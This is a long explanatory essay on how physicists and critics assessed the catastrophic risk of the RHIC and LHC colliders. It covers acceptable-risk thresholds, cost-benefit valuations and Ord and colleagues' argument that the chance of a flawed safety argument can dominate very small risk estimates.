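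The committee withdrew its reassuring wording after Kent objected, but Brookhaven's website still linked to the original version in April 2003, nearly three years after the lab's collider started.

Dar and colleagues did not change their view. De Rújula's complaint that the figure of 120 deaths is "absurd" is partly fair, since the true risk may be zero. But he and his colleagues had called the bound itself safe, and 120 is the expected number of deaths if the risk is as high as that bound allows.

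Kent also argued that expected deaths, if anything, understate the harm. People generally prefer a sure loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance, and killing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as killing one. Together, these principles imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of certain deaths from running RHIC below about ten. A limit of ten deaths corresponds to a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, a twelfth of the ceiling that Dar and colleagues had called safe.

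The comparison with certain deaths is the argument's weak point. A collider with a one-in-50-million risk of catastrophe would almost certainly harm nobody, and everyone would share the risk equally, whereas a collider sure to kill 120 people would leave grieving families and a laboratory that had known it would happen. Many people think these differences matter morally, even when the expected deaths are the same. They might justify some leniency towards small shared risks, but they would have to matter a great deal to make 60,000 expected deaths acceptable.

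### From radiation rules to one in 10²²

Kent compared the collider bounds with the risks regulators accept elsewhere. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of serious harm below 10⁻⁵ a year and to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. These figures apply to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them. Kent therefore read the policy as ruling out anything above a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that would kill six billion people reaches the same expected deaths at a yearly probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which he rounded to 10⁻¹⁵.

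This treats a rule about the risk to exposed individuals as a limit on expected deaths. If the board meant only to limit each person's own risk, the size of the population doesn't matter, and the ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is 500 times smaller than the risk the rule allows. But it is hard to imagine a regulator approving a waste site with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone in Britain. It seems the limit has to account for the number of people at risk, though the rule doesn't specify by how much.

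Counting future people lowers the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent assumed a steady population of ten billion, lifetimes of 100 years and an Earth that can support life for another billion years. That gives 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are alive at once. He left out the possibility of settling other planets, which would lower the limit further. The radiation board's guidance offers some support for counting future people, because it gives them at least the same protection as people alive now.

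For anyone unsure about this step, Kent asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the Earth habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so a person who answers yes is placing a high value on the generations that would never exist. Someone who answers no has little reason to set the acceptable chance below 10⁻¹⁵. He thought there had been too little public debate to know how most people would answer.

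The bounds on the risk from strangelets at RHIC are far too high to meet either limit. Even the lowest bound derived from the Moon, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is 2,000 times higher than the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The bound on the risk of vacuum collapse is low enough to meet both limits.

### Objections to such strict limits

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ ignores a collider's benefits, and Kent accepted that this might make it too strict. He denied that the omission weakened the argument about 120 deaths, because anyone who says that RHIC should not go ahead if it meant 120 deaths has already taken its benefits into account. Someone who relies on the benefits must also stop calling the risk negligible and argue that it is worth taking, an argument the laboratories never made in public.

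A more practical worry is that strict limits would stop all progress, since nobody can prove that any activity is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues considered the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. For strangelets, by contrast, there is a specific mechanism, and it operates only if someone runs the collider. Kent wanted critics of a strict policy to name the worthwhile activities it would forbid before rejecting it.

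Refusing every risky project could still cost too much in total. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one by itself would be worth the cost. But a laboratory can often delay a project instead of cancelling it. Kent thought more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the RHIC risk bounds a great deal. If a year's delay did as much harm as ten deaths, it would be worthwhile as long as the extra work had more than about a two-in-a-billion chance of preventing a disaster.

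Others object that people care about more than staying alive. People climb mountains and ride motorcycles, and humanity might likewise choose to accept a little danger for the sake of knowledge. Kent replied that policy counts lives because almost everyone values them, and that no other standard has as much agreement. Climbers also consent to a risk that is mostly their own, but a collider would endanger billions of people who had never heard of it and so could not consent.

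The objection that came closest to influencing policy is based on comparing a new risk with the natural risks people already live with. Kent cites a Brookhaven memo from February 2000 and reports that several people who shaped policy there and at CERN discussed an "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity. Because some people might survive, the natural risk of extinction is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. The upper limit on risk derived from exploding stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which narrowly fails the test.

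Kent was not persuaded by the test. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes, even though everyone alive today will die within about 120 years. People do not simply accept the risk from asteroids, since astronomers track dangerous ones and engineers are working on ways to deflect them. The test is also applied to one project at a time, so a hundred projects that each just passed it would together pose a hundred times the risk it allows.

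### Posner's price for the Earth

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a founder of the economic study of law, tried to express both B and L in dollars in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007) sets out his calculation for RHIC. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and its total cost at $1.7 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $400 million over ten years at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. He valued the loss from the Earth's destruction at $600 trillion and put its probability at 10⁻⁷ a year, so the expected cost of the risk is about $500 million over the same period. Including that cost gives the collider a net loss of $100 million.

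*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) explains that the $600 trillion comes from multiplying six billion people by $50,000 each, then doubling to allow for future generations. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at several million dollars, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Posner cut this figure about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks.

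Parson found the reasons for the cut unconvincing, since people also tend to overestimate small risks that they find unfamiliar or dreadful. The cut would also let a company remove most of the harm from the calculation by dividing a dangerous project into smaller ones. At $5 million a life, avoiding a risk of 1.8 in a million is worth $9 to the person who bears it. If the same risk comes as two separate hazards of 0.9 in a million each, avoiding both is worth only nine cents, because each falls below the cut-off.

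The table shows the cost of the risk from RHIC over ten years, calculated with Posner's value of life and with the $2 million per life he used for a smaller and more likely asteroid strike. The collider is worth running only if this cost is less than its net benefit of $400 million.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Cost at $50,000 a life | Cost at $2 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (Posner) | $500 million | $20 billion |
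| 2 × 10⁻⁹ (ceiling from exploding stars) | $10 million | $400 million |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² (lowest ceiling from the Moon) | $10,000 | $400,000 |

With the more usual value of life, the one-in-50-million bound is almost exactly at the break-even point. The answer therefore depends on which row of the table a person believes, and every row starts from an upper bound on the risk. Posner had picked 10⁻⁷, a figure between the two teams' published upper bounds, and treated it as an estimate. The Harvard Crimson quoted the physicist Gary Feldman's reply that "risk-benefit analysis is only useful if the risk is non-zero".

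The benefits are just as uncertain. Posner suspected that RHIC's true value might be close to zero, and if it were below about $200 million a year, the collider would not be worth building even if it were perfectly safe. Parson concluded that the numbers are too easy to change to settle the matter, and that people would use them mainly to justify decisions they had already made. That is too pessimistic about the cost-benefit analysis as a whole. We can't use it to decide whether RHIC should have run, but it shows that the two sides could have narrowed their dispute by agreeing on a value of life and a better estimate of the risk.

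Discounting has a similar effect on future lives. Stone quotes Posner's example that, at 5 per cent a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths 500 years from now. At the same rate, Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, spread over a billion years at about 100 million a year, would count as much as two billion present lives, which is less than the current population. Kent saw no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one born later. Posner worried that if every future life counted equally, the present generation would have to give up almost everything for its descendants.

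### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The limit of 10⁻²² is justified only if even a minute probability should be given full weight when the stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. The usual argument against it is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. The passer-by is almost sure this is a lie, but the stranger keeps raising the number of lives until even a minute chance that the promise is true is worth more, on average, than the wallet. Someone who always maximizes expected value would have to hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

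Ignoring any probability below some cut-off, much as Posner proposed in part, has the same problem with dividing up risks. If the cut-off is one in a million, a laboratory could run a million experiments that each carry half that risk, and together they would have a 39 per cent chance of destroying the world. The cut-off would have to apply to the combined risk of all such experiments, including those that other people run later.

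Another option is to cap L. If no catastrophe can count as worse than a trillion deaths, the threshold for a benefit worth 1,000 lives never falls below one in a billion. But with a cap, further deaths hardly matter past some point. This contradicts the principle that killing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as killing one.

Fanaticism is also harder to reject than the mugging makes it seem. A 99 per cent chance of losing a million lives is worse than the certain loss of a thousand, and a 98 per cent chance of losing a billion is worse still. Each further step that slightly lowers the probability and multiplies the deaths by a thousand seems to make things worse. After enough steps the probability is tiny, yet the gamble is still worse than the certain loss of a thousand lives. Anyone who disagrees has to identify a step at which a slightly smaller chance of a much larger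 loss is an improvement.

None of this affects the limits that count only people now alive. A threshold of one in 6.5 million is within a factor of ten of the risks that radiation regulators routinely deal with. The worry about fanaticism applies to limits such as 10⁻²², which depend on enormous numbers of people who may never exist. At that level, remote benefits matter as much as remote dangers. Kent conceded that basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves huge numbers of future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. If a physicist put the chance that a collider's discoveries would one day save humanity at one in a trillion, a figure nobody knows how to check, the formula would allow an equal risk of catastrophe, ten billion times higher than 10⁻²².

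## When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A ceiling such as one in 50 million holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Physicists make mistakes, and it is hard to believe that fewer than one in 50 million of their arguments contains a serious one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem shortly before the LHC started, in a blog post called *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. He pointed out that a physicist of the 1880s would have seen no chance that an experiment could bend space and time, because Newton's theory did not allow it. Modern physicists also know that their theories are incomplete, since nobody has managed to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity.

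Ord and colleagues then developed the point into a general method in *Probing the Improbable*. They released it in October 2008, a month after the LHC's first beam, and published it in a journal in 2010.

### The formula

Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the safety argument being sound. Reviewers want to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe. Their calculation gives them only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

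P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(¬A) is the chance that it is unsound, so the two add up to one. P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. It can be far below one, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, imagined publishing a paper to show that its author will not be impaled by a pink unicorn. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, the author's chance of being impaled is not one in 10,000.

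Ord and colleagues give an example in which reviewers put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. Even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reviewers' figure. About 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

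Refining the original calculation would therefore barely help. If the reviewers lowered their figure from one in a billion to zero, the total would still be one in a million. Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who did much of the work on black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Using that figure would also leave the total at one in a million if the chances of a flaw, and of disaster given a flaw, stayed the same. A theory can imply a probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure the theory is right.

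The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small and the stakes are very high. An extra 0.001 percentage points hardly changes a risk of 10 per cent, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire doesn't deserve attention, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths deserves some, because it comes to 1,000 expected deaths.

### Theory, model and calculation

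Ord and colleagues divided a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to make P(A) easier to estimate. For example, an astronomer estimating the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth could start from Newton's theory of gravity. The model applies the theory to the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, and the astronomer has to decide whether to include the other planets. The calculation then gives the chance of an impact.

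The theory and the model don't have to be perfectly true. They have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The middle term is the chance that the model is adequate given an adequate theory. Ord and colleagues treated the correctness of the calculation as independent of the theory and the model, because people can calculate correctly even with a wrong theory.

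"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as its example of a failed theory. Kelvin worked from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat, and got an age of 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion. Nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. But Kelvin's model was also wrong, so the case isn't purely a failure of theory. His former assistant John Perry argued in 1895 that heat moves through the Earth's deep interior more easily than Kelvin had assumed, and geologists now think this affected the estimate more than the missing radioactivity did.

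The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb had an adequate theory but an inadequate model. They expected the test on 1 March 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fast neutrons broke it up, producing tritium, a fusion fuel that made the explosion much larger. Fallout reached some of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Their mistake is an uncomfortable precedent for the colliders, because the designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high.

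Mistakes in calculation can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because some of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units and NASA's software was written for metric ones. Other mistakes show up only in extreme conditions. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very long lists.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues had no direct figures for how often risk assessments are wrong, so they looked at how often journals retract papers, citing a 2007 estimate by Cokol and colleagues. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that Ord and colleagues used in their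 example is at the low end of this range.

Retractions have become more common since then. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that journals retracted 14,717 of the 24.5 million papers indexed between 1999 and 2022 in PubMed, another biomedical database. That is 6 in 10,000, about ten times the raw rate that Ord and colleagues cited.

However, many retractions are for fraud or plagiarism rather than honest error. Ord and colleagues cited a finding that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. According to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, most later studies attribute about two-thirds or more to misconduct. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* cites a review of 2,047 retracted papers in which error accounted for 21 per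 cent. In a sample of 12,651 retracted papers, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 27 per cent of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results.

If these percentages apply to PubMed, journals retract between one and two papers in 10,000 because of errors. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only after someone notices the flaw and persuades the editors that it matters.

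To estimate how often people make calculation errors, Ord and colleagues used data from hospitals, where staff have every reason to get a dose right. Studies typically found mistakes in about 5 per cent of the drugs given, and 15 to 40 per cent of those mistakes were wrong doses, so about 1 to 2 per cent of all doses were wrong. People who assess catastrophic risks probably do arithmetic more reliably than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better. The rate they suggested, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation, is a guess.

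They also cited *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers* (García-Berthou and Alcaraz, 2004), which recalculated published p-values from other numbers in the same papers. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In *Nature*, 11.6 per cent of the published p-values did not match the recalculated ones, and in the *British Medical Journal*, 11.1 per cent did not. Most of the errors were small. Only about one in 27 would have changed a result from statistically significant to not significant, which is roughly 0.4 per cent of all the results.

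*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found at least one inconsistent p-value in half of 16,695 articles. About 13 per cent of the articles had a gross inconsistency, one that could change whether a result counted as significant.

### Errors in physics

It is unclear how far error rates from medicine and psychology apply to theoretical physics. Physicists can often check a result by deriving it another way, and the LHC's safety papers received far more scrutiny than an ordinary article. Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that Ord and colleagues had ignored this scrutiny. The scrutiny should lower the chance of a flaw, though nobody has measured by how much.

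Newer evidence from physics and neighbouring fields suggests that serious errors are not rare there either. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on a collection of papers that their authors withdrew from the main online archive for physics, mathematics and computer science. They withdrew 6,018 of them because of critical errors, such as a faulty proof or a wrong analysis. That is roughly one in 400 of the about 2.5 million papers in the archive at the time. Many of the withdrawn papers had not yet been peer reviewed, but authors don't withdraw every paper with a serious error.

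Errors can also survive for decades in papers that many physicists use. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) checks a standard 2006 paper on a proposed extension of the Standard Model by rewriting its proofs in Lean, a computer language that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The 2006 paper's main theorem turned out to be false. Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper partly because an error seemed unlikely, and it was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to check this way. The theorem fails only in a borderline case, so the error probably has little effect on later work.

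Experts also make mistakes in calculations they have already worked through. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with known answers and tested AI systems on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the AI's answers proved right. Even three wrong solutions out of 50 would be an error rate of 6 per cent. A typical problem would take an expert about a day or less, so each is perhaps comparable to a few steps of a safety argument. However, the experts had less reason to check their answers than CERN's reviewers had to check theirs.

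In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit another set of 50 expert-written questions, on the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The physicists found defects in 30 of them. These defects include ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers, so the count overstates the rate of wrong results, although a missing assumption can also invalidate a safety argument.

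AI systems can now search for mistakes in thousands of papers, but the resulting counts need careful interpretation. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers about AI and reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Depending on where the papers appeared, 24 to 36 per cent had at least one potentially substantive mistake. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three older and smaller AI models labelled most of the articles they read as having "clear errors", and the share varied much more by model than by journal.

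The collider safety papers are a more relevant sample, and critics have found several errors in them. The 1999 assurance about black holes did not account for the possibility of extra dimensions, the first version of the RHIC review left out strangelets that would shatter, and the main paper on black holes underestimated how many black holes would stay in the Earth. None of these errors overturned the conclusion that the colliders were safe.

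The chance that a safety argument is flawed depends on what counts as a flaw. If every error counts, a long argument almost certainly has one, but a catastrophe remains very unlikely. If only errors that hide a real danger count, flaws are much rarer and far more serious. Either definition works in the formula as long as P(¬A), the chance of a flaw, and P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, both use it. Combining an error rate that includes misprints and rounding mistakes with a high chance of disaster given an error would overstate the risk.

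### The argument applied to RHIC

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the argument from exploding stars, which puts a ceiling of one in 50 million on the risk of strangelets over ten years at RHIC. They counted around 30 steps in it. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake in the modelling or the calculation, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent

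This is about 150,000 times the ceiling. A one-in-10,000 chance of error in just one step would be 5,000 times the ceiling. At the one-in-a-thousand rate they suggested for simple calculations, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 3 per cent.

A mistake in the argument wouldn't necessarily mean a catastrophe, so these ratios don't mean that the true risk was thousands of times higher. Many mistakes would also matter little. If one step were wrong by a factor of two, the ceiling might rise from one in 50 million to one in 25 million. But the formula shows that the possibility of error can easily dominate the risk. If the argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is just one in 150,000, the possible flaw adds as much risk as the ceiling itself allows.

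The second piece of evidence from Ord and colleagues is RHIC, which they took as proof that experts can miss an important flaw in a safety argument. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored survivorship. The omission did not make RHIC dangerous, and the correction has its own weak points because it relies on a complicated model of when planets formed. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the original argument was sound on this point and the mistake was in the correction. Either way, experts disagreed about whether a central step was valid, which is a reason not to trust the argument to one part in many millions.

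### Why several arguments are better than one

No argument has a zero chance of being wrong, but Ord and colleagues argued that their method does not make every safety case hopeless. They said that a second, independent argument lowers the chance of error, since both would have to fail. They thought the LHC's three-layer case on black holes was a good example, because each layer is needed only if the ones before it fail.

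Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, applied the same reasoning in *It is hard not to write satire* (2008) to a claim raised in court that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets might explode. He counted about seven independent arguments against the claim. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven were wrong would be 10⁻²¹. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be 10⁻¹⁴.

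Multiplying the chances this way is correct only if the arguments are independent. Seven arguments that share a weak point may be little better than one. The theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets, for example, all rely on the same theory of the forces between quarks.

Ord and colleagues also recommended ways to make each argument more reliable. Other people should repeat the calculations independently and check whether other theories and models predict the same risk. Where a method also predicts smaller and more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with what happens. One team should try to assess the risk objectively while a rival team of devil's advocates tries to show that there is a danger. They thought such methods could often reduce the chance of an error by several orders of magnitude.

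### What they concluded about the LHC

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Since the total risk can't be smaller than the part that comes from flaws, limiting expected deaths to *l* among 6.5 billion people requires

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*

"Probing the Improbable" uses an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. To stay within it, the chance of a flaw in the LHC's safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper describes it as very bold to put the chance of a flaw much below one in 1,000, but allows one in 10,000 for the sake of argument. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be no more than 0.15 per cent (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015).

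The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of a flaw and for a limit of ten deaths, which is close to the number Kent guessed most people would accept.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest chance of disaster given a flaw, for 1,000 expected deaths | Highest chance of disaster given a flaw, for 10 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0015% | 0.000015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.00015% |
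| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 1 million | 15% | 0.15% |

Ord and colleagues wrote that people have very little idea what value to give the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They did not claim it was above 0.15 per cent, only that nobody should assume a value that low without a substantial argument. They could find no plausible combination of the three numbers that met the limit without such an argument to justify either great confidence or a disregard of expected deaths.

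Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 safety report "should not be the final word". They thought CERN would need further work to go ahead on that report alone, covering the chance of a flaw in its argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw, the acceptable number of expected deaths, and the value of future generations and other life on Earth. They wanted people from outside theoretical physics to take part. Their paper contains no estimate of the risk from the LHC, and they did not call for CERN to abandon the machine. They accepted that additional arguments and independent checks could greatly reduce the chance of a flaw, and expected the LHC to go ahead anyway.

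Other accounts made the conclusion sound stronger. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the paper states that the LHC's risks "are larger than the official estimates". The paper supports this only in the sense that allowing for error normally raises an estimate close to zero. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reported on a talk Ord gave in Oxford in July 2008 and described him as concluding that CERN should not switch on the LHC. Mangano, who was in the audience, objected that anyone could use the same one-in-a-thousand figure against any activity. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival.

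In its headline, the magazine confused the chance of a flaw with the chance of a disaster. In a correction, it reported that Ord himself put the risk from switching on the LHC at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. For 6.5 billion people, that is between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths, so even the lower figure exceeds the paper's illustrative limit. Sandberg wrote that October that the three of them were "emphatically not against the LHC", and thought that Mangano had "fixed the black hole argument". People who accept the same formula can reach very different views, because nobody can measure either the chance of a flaw or the chance of disaster given one.

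### Could a flaw make the risk lower?

Allowing for mistakes in a safety argument makes the risk more uncertain, and Ord and colleagues argued that it should also raise the estimate when the risk is very small. They accepted that it might not do so for risks in general, because a flawed argument could have overstated the danger. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, because a probability can't go below zero, while it can rise by much more. By the same reasoning, if someone claimed to have proved that a collider is almost certain to destroy the Earth, allowing for a mistake in the proof would lower the estimated risk.

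This reply is correct if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is higher than the reviewers' original figure. That is usually safe to assume when the figure is one in a billion, but it could be false. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that if every reasonable alternative theory also made the disaster extremely unlikely, a failure of the first theory would hardly change the risk.

The objection is stronger when the original figure is an upper bound, such as the estimate that the risk from strangelets at RHIC was at most one in 50 million. If the argument from exploding stars failed, there would still be theoretical reasons to doubt that RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet, and someone who trusted those reasons could put the risk far below one in 50 million. A flaw in the argument would remove the support for the bound without showing that the true risk was above it.

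### Applying the argument to itself

*Probing the Improbable* is also an argument, so it may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues agreed, and calculated how much difference this would make. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken and that people should take the reviewers' one in a billion at face value. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million. Combining the two gives

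(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is one in ten million, still a hundred times the reviewers' figure. Doubting the method lowers the estimate, but even someone 99 per cent sure that the method is wrong would arrive at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the reviewers' figure.

The paper contains two slips, neither of which affects its conclusions. Ord and colleagues called the lost spacecraft the "Mars Climate Observer", and they printed P(X|A) instead of P(X|¬A) in their reply about whether a flaw could lower the risk.

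One of the studies they relied on for error rates had a more serious problem. Besides checking p-values, García-Berthou and Alcaraz had tested whether the last digits of numbers published in *Nature* were spread evenly from 0 to 9, as they expected. They found that the digits were not, and blamed careless rounding. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that their test was meant for continuous quantities, although a last digit can only be a whole number. With a suitable test, the unevenness was no longer statistically significant. The mistake had gone unnoticed for two years in a widely read paper about statistical mistakes, but it did not affect the finding that about 11 per cent of p-values were wrong.

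In *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008) then criticized Jeng for stopping there. They collected another 190 p-values from *Nature* and found that the last digits were clearly uneven after all. The most likely cause was researchers' and journals' preference for publishing significant results, not careless rounding. García-Berthou and Alcaraz had used an invalid test and probably given the wrong explanation, but they were right that the digits were uneven.

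## How low a probability safety arguments can establish

To find the risk added by a possible mistake in a safety argument, the chance of the mistake must be multiplied by P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For strangelets at RHIC, the argument from exploding stars gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues wrote that a one-in-10,000 chance of error in just one of its steps would overshadow that figure. But the risk this error adds is 10⁻⁴ × P(X|¬A), which exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁹ only when P(X|¬A) is above 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000. If P(X|¬A) were one in a million, the possible error would add 10⁻¹⁰ a year, a twentieth of the upper limit.

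### The chance of disaster after a failed argument

There are good reasons to think this chance is tiny. Most mistakes in a long calculation change the answer without reversing it, and even a mistake that destroyed the argument would not make strange matter stable. For black holes, Giddings and Mangano wrote that "a sequence of unlikely things would have to be true" before anyone needed their evidence from stars. Gravity would have to become strong at energies the LHC can reach, which they thought most physicists considered somewhat unlikely. The theory of Hawking radiation would have to be wrong, along with the more general quantum arguments for decay. The black holes would still have to lose their charge. If someone gave these three conditions probabilities of one in ten, one in 10,000 and one in 100, the chance of all three would be one in ten million.

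Multiplying conditions like this can also mislead. The forum post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* warns that almost anything looks improbable if people list everything that must go right for it and leave out the other ways it could happen. Its main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in the 1930s called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, answered that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. According to the post, nothing in the physics of the time justified a figure as low as 10 per cent. Fermi later oversaw the building of the first reactor. The 1999 assurance about black holes similarly left out the possibility of extra dimensions.

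Others think nobody can assign a value to P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues came close to this view. A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* went further, arguing that without data on an alleged danger, the calculation leaves people as uncertain as they were before. In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Crease (2016) separates "established" probabilities, such as those of coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive" ones, which people derive from untested assumptions with no record of outcomes. Crease thinks acting on fictive probabilities would be folly, and objects to using "unknown unknowns" as a reason to close colliders.

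But if a guess of one in a thousand is worthless because no record supports it, a guess of one in a billion is worthless for the same reason. Crease's rule amounts to a decision about who has to produce evidence. It favours running the machine, but a critic who thinks the laboratory should produce it could use the same distinction to argue for waiting.

General statistics on how often experts are wrong can't supply the missing number either. In the forum discussion *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, one participant reasoned that the majority view among scientists is sometimes overturned, and guessed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth. Another replied that the same reasoning would give any minority theory a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The probabilities of 1,001 mutually contradictory theories would then add up to more than one. The first participant conceded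 that the rule could not apply in every case. A track record can show how often the majority is wrong, but not which of the many alternatives is true, and very few of those alternatives involve the Earth being destroyed.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) asks what people should believe when an argument might be flawed. Suppose a statistical model gives a politician a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of re-election, and there is no other information. That figure is the confidence *inside* the argument, but the confidence *outside* it should be much lower, because programmers write faulty code and staff mix up the candidates' names more often than once in a billion times. If the model is broken, a reader should return to their starting estimate of about 50 per cent.

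In a lottery, by contrast, the possibility of a mistake makes little difference. Suppose Bob has one ticket among a billion. Someone may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or the draw may be rigged, but there is no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favour, so his chance of winning stays at about one in a billion. Doubt about an argument therefore matters only when people would have believed something very different without it.

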